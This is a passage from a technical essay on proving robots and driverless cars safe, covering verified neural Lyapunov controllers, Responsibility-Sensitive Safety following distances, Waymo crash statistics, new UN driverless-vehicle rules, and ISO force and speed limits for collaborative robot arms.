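Other researchers keep the network and train a Lyapunov function, *V*, alongside it. *V* assigns a number to every state of the robot, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction drains that energy until the ball rests at the bottom. Similarly, if *V* always falls, the robot must approach its goal.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, state this for a robot that moves in discrete time steps. They choose a box of states around the goal and a threshold ρ. The proved region consists of all states in the box with *V* below ρ, and it must meet three conditions:

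- *V* is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else.
- At each step *V* falls by at least a fixed fraction κ, so *V*(next) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(now).
- The next state is still in the box.

A robot that starts in the region stays there forever, because after each step *V* is still below ρ and the robot is still in the box, so the same argument applies to the next step. If κ is 0.1, *V* falls to about 0.5% of its starting value within 50 steps. The verifier has to examine only one step from each state, just as the invariant behind the proved braking rule extends a proof about one decision to thousands. The proof also establishes safety if every state in the region is safe, for example if none puts a drone below the ground.

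A small example from Yang and colleagues shows why the wording of the conditions matters. A point moves on a plane, and each step brings it 10% closer to the centre. If *V* is the square of its distance from the centre, *V* falls by 19% per step. A point that starts anywhere in a square box around the centre, even in a corner, moves inward and stays in the box, so the whole box is safe. Earlier methods accepted only the largest region of the form "*V* below some value" that fits inside the box, which here is a circle covering 79% of it. The new conditions can also accept the corners because they check separately that the point stays in the box.

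### Training with counterexamples

For a neural controller nobody can usually write down a suitable *V* by hand, so *V* is often a network too. Yang and colleagues give it a form that is positive everywhere except at the goal, which satisfies the first condition automatically. They then train it and the controller together:

1. Pick many random states in the box and adjust each one step by step to make the violation of the other two conditions as large as possible.
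2. Add the resulting states to a growing collection of counterexamples.
3. Adjust both networks to reduce the violations, while also rewarding them for including more starting states in the region.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more violations.
5. Run a verifier on the whole box. If it fails, reduce ρ and try again.

The search in the first step is fast but can miss violations, so only the last step proves anything. The earlier *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used the verifier itself to find counterexamples, so every round took a lot of computation.

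Networks trained on counterexamples can satisfy the conditions but still be slow to verify. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Shi, Li and colleagues addressed this by using the verifier's kind of calculation during training. They cut the box into small pieces, calculated an upper bound on the worst violation in each piece, and trained the networks to lower those bounds. Whenever a piece failed, they cut it in two. They then gave the final set of pieces to the verifier as a starting point.

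| System | Numbers in the state | Verification time, trained on counterexamples | Verification time, trained on limits | Share of the box proved, trained on limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Not available | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | Not available | 16 s | 0.9% |
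| Drone | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Drone with a laser scanner | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

The last column is the proved volume that Shi and colleagues report, divided by the volume of their box. This ratio makes the larger systems look worse than they are, because a region with the same relative width in every direction fills much less of the box as dimensions are added. In eight dimensions, a box with 43% of the original width in every direction has only 0.1% of the volume. Similarly, the new region for the drone with a scanner has 164 times the volume of the old one, but is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

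That drone's box was already small, extending 10 centimetres above and below the target height and allowing 36 degrees of tilt either way. The two drones and the aircraft also move only within a vertical plane. To verify the drone that carries a scanner, the verifier had to examine 2.7 billion pieces of the box, even with a list of 20 million pieces produced during training. Without that list, it did not finish within 12 hours.

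### More dimensions, weaker proofs

A drone that can move in all directions has 12 numbers in its state: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of turn. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for systems up to this size. They treated motion as continuous, which makes the fall in *V* harder to bound, and their guarantees weakened as the systems grew:

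- For the pole on a cart, they proved a region more than 330 times as large as the best earlier one, but the check took 21 hours.
- For the drone in a vertical plane, they proved in 58 hours that it never leaves a certain set of states, but not that it reaches its goal.
- For the full drone, they simulated more than a million flights from random starting states. All of them reached the goal, but a longer search could often still find states where *V* failed to fall.

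With no failures in a million such random starts, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence about the simulated drone, but it comes from testing and is not a proof. The remaining counterexamples mean that this *V* can't be used to prove the drone won't crash, but they don't show that it would.

Work from 2026 has improved the methods more than it has widened the range of systems they handle. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) choose network structures for *V* that leave less to verify, and they enlarge the proved region without retraining. They tested only the pendulum and the path-following vehicle. They also exclude a small area around the goal, where the required fall in *V* approaches zero and becomes hard to verify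 numerically. The proof can therefore show that the system gets close to its goal, but not that it settles there exactly.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses a different guarantee, that any two paths draw closer together over time. It describes a controller, trained in 644 seconds, for a drone with ten state variables. Some simulated flights left the verified region. The controller brought them back, but the theorem does not cover the time they spent outside it.

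*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives six to twelve state variables as the limit for exactly verifying neural Lyapunov functions. An ordinary robot arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint.

### From small controllers to robot foundation models

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems, and each team chooses from several types of computer that cost the same to rent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang, Shi and Li's groups used. Each set of problems may take at most six hours in total, and a typical problem is to determine whether small changes to one image can alter a classifier's answer.

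The 2026 problems included a classifier based on VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. Verifiers can attempt networks of this size because each problem covers only a tiny set of inputs. A Lyapunov proof has to cover a whole box of states, so the networks in these proofs are far smaller. The controller for the drone whose state is described by ten numbers has two layers of 32 units and fewer than 3,000 weights and constants.

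The purely learned robot model OpenVLA has about seven billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the drone's controller and about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Faster verifiers alone would not be enough to verify it, because somebody would also have to specify which images and instructions the proof should cover and what the robot must do in response. For now, engineers who want to use such a model can leave it unverified and put a verified safety controller behind it.

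Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category closer to robotics. In this category, a neural network controls a physical system described by differential equations, so a verifier has to analyse the network and the system together (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

### When the checker is wrong

The tools that produce these proofs can contain errors. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier team's program for verifying the vertical take-off aircraft had skipped parts of the box. Once they corrected the program, the earlier training method no longer worked for that aircraft. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods did not ensure that the controller would hold the system still at its goal, which invalidated the stability guarantee.

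VNN-COMP discourages such errors by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is a harder problem. Many verifiers prove properties of a network computed with exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the problem's rules, so in principle a proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that counterexamples must now obey the limits on inputs exactly, but acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how a computer runs the network. Bohrer and colleagues dealt with rounding in their braking controller by proving that its whole-number arithmetic was safe. A neural controller would need a similar argument, or at least a margin larger than any rounding error.

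### What provability costs

The performance loss varies widely between tasks. It was half a percentage point for handwritten digits, ten points for colour photographs, nothing measurable for Pong, and 4% for the running robot. The Lyapunov papers mainly measure the size of the region and the verification time, so they give little evidence on whether a provable controller is slower or uses more energy than an ordinary one.

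A small proved region may matter more, because the guarantee no longer applies if a gust of wind tilts a drone beyond that region, even if the controller would have recovered. The true safe region is often larger than the proved one, but an engineer can't rely on the unproved part without other evidence.

Training for one verifier may also help little with another. Xiao and colleagues cite networks that were trained for one approximate checking method. A different method could prove fewer than 10% of cases for these networks. A team that changes its verifier may have to retrain its controller.

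Most of these proofs also assume that the equations of motion are known. If a drone picks up a parcel, its mass changes and the old proof no longer applies. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) starts from measurements instead, and reports a formal proof that a neural controller can hold a levitated iron ball at a chosen height. The ball's state has only three numbers, so this is an early step towards proofs for robots whose equations of motion are unknown.

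For a pendulum or a hovering drone, an engineer could also use a conventional linear controller, which is much easier to verify. But a neural controller can have a larger proved region, as Yang and colleagues found for their drone. I think that is a good reason to use these methods for fast, well-understood tasks, such as keeping a robot upright, but not yet for deciding how it should handle unfamiliar objects.

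### A controller that sees through a camera

Most of these theorems assume that the controller knows the robot's exact state. The drone with a laser scanner is an exception. Its scanner provides six distance readings, and a second network estimates the drone's height, tilt and speeds from them. The state used in the proof has eight numbers, four for the drone and four for the errors in those estimates, so the proof covers the controller and the estimator together.

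This was possible because a simple formula gives the scanner's readings. Above flat ground, the distance along a laser beam is the drone's height divided by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. At a height of one metre, the scanner measures 1.12 metres along a beam at 27 degrees. If someone leaves a box on the floor, the formula is wrong and the theorem no longer applies. Yang and colleagues also assume that the readings are noise-free, and they leave camera images to future work.

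No comparable formula gives the pixel values that a camera will record in every hospital corridor, whatever the light and whoever walks past. A proof about a camera-based robot therefore usually covers only what happens after software has converted the images into positions and speeds. For example, VIPER's decision tree for Pong receives the ball's position, not the screen image. If the software that locates the ball is wrong, the tree can miss the ball even though the proof is correct.

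Researchers can verify some properties of the perception network separately. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the complete control system. Engineers can also design a controller that tolerates position errors up to, for example, 3 centimetres, and then test how often the camera software's errors exceed that limit. But 3,000 independent test images without a larger error would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. At 30 frames per second, the software could still exceed the limit as often as once every 33 seconds on average.

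## Driverless vehicles: checkable rules against end-to-end learning

A driverless car relies on cameras and other imperfect sensors while travelling at up to 30 metres per second among drivers who don't always obey the rules. Two approaches to designing such cars are now in use. In a modular car, one part of the software locates surrounding vehicles and people, another plans what to do, and a third steers and brakes. Engineers can write a specification for each part. In an end-to-end car, one neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving, so there may be no list of objects or written plan to check. Many designs fall between the two.

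### Rules for not causing a crash

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published rules for the planning part of a modular car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call these rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving, which they considered a thousand times better than human drivers. They calculated that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

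They also rejected the goal of never being in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if its neighbours all steer into it, and its designers could rule this out only by leaving it parked. RSS instead requires that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The model is the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In plain words, the five rules are:

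- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't force your way through just because you have priority.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and software bugs. A car with neither could still decide to pull out in front of a lorry. RSS is meant to rule out such decisions.

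### How much road the first rule needs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the first rule into a minimum following distance. They imagine that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes until it stops. The gap must be at least

*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + ρ*a*)²/(2*b_min*) − *v_f*²/(2*b_max*)

where

- *v* is the rear car's speed and *v_f* is the front car's
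- ρ is the rear car's response time
- *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time
- *b_min* is the least it will then brake
- *b_max* is the hardest the front car might brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The first three terms are the linen cart's rule for a stationary obstacle, written with different symbols. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

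Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s², *b_min* = 4 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s². Before braking, the rear car travels about 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second. It then needs 124 metres to stop, while the front car needs 56, so the gap must be about 83 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to about 42 metres.

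The table shows what such choices would mean for a motorway lane where every car is 5 metres long, travels at 30 metres per second and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Response time | Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,310 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 53 m | 1,860 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
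| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 139 m | 750 |

In the last row, the rear car makes no assumption about the front car's brakes, so it has to allow for that car stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could not flow at such distances. But any limit on the front car's braking is an environment assumption that may be false. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumes 8, its stopping distance is 11 metres shorter than expected. A rear car at the minimum distance that reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule permits will then hit it.

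No theorem can determine the right limit, because a higher one reduces risk but also reduces traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these numbers, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. The table also leaves out lane changes. If a car keeps 83 metres clear on a busy motorway, other drivers will be tempted to move into the gap, and the car may have to drop back each time one does.

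### Proving the rule, one neighbour at a time

When the gap becomes too short, RSS prescribes a response. For ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. It must then brake by at least *b_min* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off while the gap is too short. The proof shows that this response prevents a collision between one safe moment and the next, because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and responding from that point leaves enough room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that there would be no crashes if every road user met the assumptions and responded this way.

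*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked version of this proof for motion along the lane, using KeYmaera X, the theorem prover also used to verify the ground robot's braking rule. The paper also proves that the rule is optimal. The researchers then derived Python code from the model in steps that preserve the proof, and used it to simulate cars. Monitors measured how well the simulated cars agreed with the model. These simulations can reveal a mismatch between the rule and a car's behaviour, but they don't measure what happens to traffic when thousands of cars follow the rule.

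The rules also take little computation to apply. The car calculates the acceleration limit that each nearby vehicle imposes and applies the strictest one. With 20 vehicles nearby, it does 20 short calculations and doesn't have to compute how all 20 might move together.

A sensible driver might speed up a little when someone approaches too fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left this requirement out of RSS because it would have spoiled both the quick calculation and the proof. With it, the car might have to speed up for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front, and the planner would have to consider all the vehicles at once to resolve the conflict.

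### Checking perception separately

RSS protects the car only from vehicles the car has detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose checking detection separately on recorded data, which is possible because the detection software doesn't affect what happens in the recording. Planning is harder to check this way because other drivers react to what the car does.

They say that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough for their target of one death per billion hours, provided that at least two independent sensing systems can detect every object. A rough calculation shows why having two systems helps. If one system makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours, the rule of three puts its error rate below 3 in 100,000 per hour, at 95% confidence. The chance that two independent systems both fail in the same hour is then below about 9 in 10 billion, which meets the target.

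As with the nuclear inspection robot, this works only if the two systems fail independently, but heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser scanners together. If conditions defeat both systems in one hour out of a million, the true error rate is about a thousand times the target, yet 100,000 hours of recordings would probably not include such an hour.

### Aurora's fixed rules around a learned driver

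Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, uses machine learning for much of its driving software but keeps some rules explicit, a design it calls "Verifiable AI". The Texas traffic code, for example, doesn't specify how quickly a truck should slow down when another driver cuts in front of it. That takes judgement, which a network can learn from examples. But the code also contains clear rules that every driver must obey. Aurora calls these rules invariants and doesn't want to rely on the system learning them from examples.

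This division limits what engineers have to check. A program can search every simulated or recorded mile for cases where a truck crossed the stop line while the light was red, because that question has a yes-or-no answer. Whether the truck slowed down gracefully is partly a matter of taste. Aurora describes its aim in *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) as combining extensive use of AI with rigorous verification. Its *AI Transparency* adds that engineers can verify the system efficiently because it is transparent. The learned parts use graph neural networks and the transformer-style designs also common in language models.

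Aurora expects that systems described as end-to-end either aren't end-to-end in practice or won't stay that way, because their developers will also need a way to make them follow rules. Aurora is not a neutral source here, since it is comparing its own product with a rival approach.

### The case for training everything together

Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known developers of end-to-end driving. The argument for their approach is that useful information gets lost between modules. Suppose the perception module passes on a cyclist's position, size and speed. A human driver would also notice the cyclist glancing over one shoulder, which often comes before a turn. The planner can't use the glance unless an engineer included it in the perception module's output. A network trained as a whole can learn to use any detail in the images that improves its driving.

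Training the parts together also focuses learning on the errors that most affect driving. A perception module trained by itself may be rewarded as much for measuring a parked van more precisely as for noticing a child behind it. Training the complete system on the quality of its driving gives more weight to noticing the child. When the company moves to a new city, it can collect more examples instead of rewriting rules. Written rules tend to need exceptions, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

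These are good reasons to expect end-to-end systems to drive well, but they don't provide a way to check that a particular system does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that if a driverless car kills someone, people need to know why. They also point out that RSS doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers could put it behind an end-to-end network as a safety controller. But RSS needs the speed of the car in front and the gap to it to apply the distance formula. A network that produces only steering and braking commands doesn't supply these numbers, so its developers would have to add a separate perception system. They could keep the learned driving, but the car would no longer be purely end-to-end.

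### Waymo's mixture

Waymo has chosen a mixed design like this. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model with two main components. A fast component combines camera, laser and radar data over time. It produces recognisable objects and their meanings, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other networks can use but people can't readily interpret. A slower component, trained on images and language, handles situations that need more complicated reasoning.

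The embeddings let Waymo keep details that a list of objects would lose, as the end-to-end developers recommend, while the objects give engineers something to check. Waymo lists realistic simulation and clear feedback for training among the design's advantages. It also says that the design lets it validate the car's driving for correctness and safety while the car is on the road. A check that relies on the list of objects has the same weakness as RSS, because it cannot account for a pedestrian missing from the list.

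### Waymo's crash record

Waymo was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The figures for Waymo's ten largest areas add up to at least 3,600 cars. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

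Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The 95% intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses and which is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a count of rare events.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
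|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even the upper end of the interval is about 85% below the human rate. The counts include every crash of these types, regardless of who was at fault.

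The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the correction explains only a small part of the advantage.

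Other differences are harder to adjust for. Waymo acknowledges that it can't match human and Waymo driving by time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also acknowledges that its cities had no significant snow, though that should change with Denver, which opened in September. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Hubbard adds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, so empty cars would lower Waymo's injury rate somewhat even if they crashed just as often.

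An outside study avoids part of this last problem by counting crashes, not just injuries. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate records and events that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. Treating the 64 crashes as random events gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for this reduction.

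The result depends on the researchers' judgement, because they counted only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies as serious enough to report. But Waymo would have needed about 200 such crashes to match human drivers, so misclassifying a few crashes would make little difference. The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

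American companies must report crashes but don't have to report how far they drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. A crash count without mileage can mislead in either direction. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

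The record doesn't settle the argument between checkable rules and end-to-end learning. Waymo's mixed design is the only one with a published rate, and its good results could be due as much to its sensors, maps and choice of roads as to how it divides up its software.

### What miles can show and a theorem can't

A crash rate reflects everything that happens on the road, including undetected pedestrians, worn brakes and drivers who behave in ways no model allows for. It therefore tests the assumptions on which an RSS proof depends. As evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on the roads they have used, the company's crash figures are far better than such a proof.

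The crash figures are weaker evidence about a new version of the software, because they combine several years of changing software, while passengers ride with the latest version. The fleet drove 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so a new version that drove much worse than people would soon show up in the figures. Deaths are rarer, so they take longer to measure. At the same pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and nearly 150 years to drive Mobileye's 30 billion.

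A proof about the planner applies from the first day, and it still applies after an update if the checked rules still limit what the planner can do. It can also expose dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash. A car that follows 20 metres behind others at 30 metres per second may have a low crash rate for a long time, because the car in front seldom makes an emergency stop, but its driving would count as unsafe under RSS from the start.

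Rear-end collisions show a limit of both kinds of evidence. They account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and Waymo has 48% fewer of them than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections. The published totals don't show how many of the rear-end collisions happened with the Waymo car in front. RSS can't prevent that kind, because it makes the car behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. A driverless car in front can at most avoid braking in ways that surprise people.

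### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. To show this, its manufacturer must provide several kinds of evidence:

- an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
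- simulations, track tests and trials on real roads
- proof that the simulation tools are credible
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in use
- a data recorder in each vehicle.

The manufacturer must gather the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the draft relies on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance figures. In GlobalAutoRegs, a record of the negotiations, Japan's representative likewise describes less emphasis on strict pass-or-fail tests.

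The rules exist in two versions. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law, including those, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month of adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027.

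The European Union's 2022 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, already took a similar approach. It requires manufacturers to supplement performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because automated driving systems are too complex to assess by tests alone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* identifies the same standard as the central principle of the UN rules.

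Federal rules in the United States require less before a car goes on the road. Companies must report crashes, but the guidance on how to establish safety is voluntary. In July 2026 the federal road-safety regulator began revising that guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, verification and construction zones among the proposed topics. Waymo paused its freeway service in November because of construction zones. The comment period runs until July 2027.

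None of these rules requires a mathematical proof or prescribes a design. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, calls the UN regulation "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). In practice, a safety case is probably easier to write for a modular car. Its manufacturer can argue separately that the car detects other vehicles, keeps a safe distance and obeys traffic law, and can use a proof to support the claim about distance. The developer of an end-to-end system has to support all three claims mainly with tests of the complete car.

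Much of that testing will take place in simulators, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a weak basis for it. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts one driving program's crash rate, but a new version of the program occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers never learned to be confused by it, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes. The requirement for credible simulation tools addresses this problem in principle, but a manufacturer may have to re-establish that credibility whenever its cars start to drive differently. Modular cars need simulators too, but manufacturers have less to establish by simulation when they have already proved the following distance safe.

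## Robots built so weak or slow that contact can be shown to be safe

A robot arm on a workbench can be so light and slow that a blow from it hurts slightly at most. If its designers can show this, they don't have to prove that the software never moves the arm into someone. To show it, they need to know the arm's mass, its top speed and how much force each part of the human body tolerates. A driverless car has to avoid hitting people because it is too heavy and fast for a collision to be harmless.

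The international standards body ISO described this approach, called power and force limiting, in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers the installation of industrial robots, includes the specification's limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The new edition also applies the term "collaborative" only to whole applications, and no longer to robots themselves, because an arm that is safe on its own becomes dangerous when fitted with a blade.

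### From a tolerable force to a speed limit

Suppose a hospital linen cart has an arm that hands out towels, and the arm swings into a nurse's chest. ISO's model treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The arm moves at speed *v* and has effective mass *m_R*, the mass that takes part in the collision. The nurse's chest is at rest and has effective mass *m_H*. The spring represents the nurse's soft tissue and has stiffness *k*.

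1. The tissue compresses until the arm and the chest move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *m_R v*/(*m_R* + *m_H*).
2. By then, the kinetic energy has fallen by ½μ*v*², where μ = 1/(1/*m_H* + 1/*m_R*).
3. The compressed tissue now holds this energy. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

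If *F* is the largest permitted force, *v* is the highest permitted speed. The force peaks at greatest compression, so whether the arm then bounces off doesn't affect the peak.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists values from ISO/TS 15066. The force limit is 140 newtons for both the chest and the hand. The chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg, and the hand has 75 newtons per millimetre and 0.6 kg. For impacts shorter than half a second, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons, except on the face and skull. The robot arm's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of its payload, so an empty arm with 11 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 5.5 kg.

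For the chest, μ is 4.84 kg and the speed limit is 280/√(4.84 × 25,000), or about 0.81 metres per second. For the hand, μ is 0.54 kg and the limit is 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.39 metres per second. The table shows the same calculation for heavier arms.

| Arm | Effective mass | Chest | Face | Hand, free to move | Hand, trapped against a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 kg of moving parts, empty | 5.5 kg | 0.81 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
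| The same arm with 3 kg of towels | 8.5 kg | 0.67 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 30 kg of moving parts, 10 kg payload | 25 kg | 0.45 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

A heavier arm hardly changes the limit for a free hand, because even a light arm knocks the hand aside. A trapped hand can't recoil, so μ equals the arm's whole effective mass. The lower force limit for sustained contact also applies.

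The last column applies a correction that Zanella and colleagues recommend. The specification lowers the force limit for sustained contact but still assumes that the hand can recoil, which would allow the lightest arm to move at 0.70 metres per second. In the spring model, an arm at that speed would press on a trapped hand with about 450 newtons, far above even the limit for brief impacts.

The rule for the arm's effective mass is also rough, because the true value depends on the arm's pose and direction of motion. For one common research arm, Zanella and colleagues found that the average speed permitted under the rule was 56% to 90% of that permitted by a more exact calculation, depending on the body part. In some poses, such a rule can instead permit speeds that are too high.

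### Holding the arm to its limit

Gearing can physically keep an arm below its permitted speed, and weak motors can limit how hard it keeps pressing after an impact. A faster, stronger arm needs a verified monitor to enforce the limits. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes an arm respond as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster. The arm does move faster in their simulations, but the safety argument then depends on more software.

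Engineers can also measure the contact force directly. ISO (2023) has published test methods for this and requirements for the measuring devices. The robot drives into a device that imitates the stiffness of a body part and records the force. For a hand, the force must stay below 280 newtons for the first half-second and below 140 newtons after that.

Measurements can justify a higher speed than the specification's formula allows. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested robot arms covered with a soft skin connected to the emergency stop. In a clamping test, the measurements allowed a speed of 0.45 metres per second, while the formula allowed 0.13.

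### Where the pain limits come from

The force limits are meant to mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, explain that some of ISO's limits come from a study of 100 people, but these cover only clamping by fairly sharp objects. The limits for blunt contact and impacts come from older literature and are preliminary.

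To provide better pain thresholds, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank to press a small block into the volunteer at 1 millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch to report slight pain. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the volunteer a little faster each time until it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

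The researchers propose a limit of 110 newtons instead of 280 for blunt impacts on the chest. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so the empty towel arm would have to slow from 0.81 to 0.32 metres per second. The researchers propose 250 newtons for the back of the hand, which would change little. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later trial with 37 people, also found that results vary considerably between studies because contact conditions differ.

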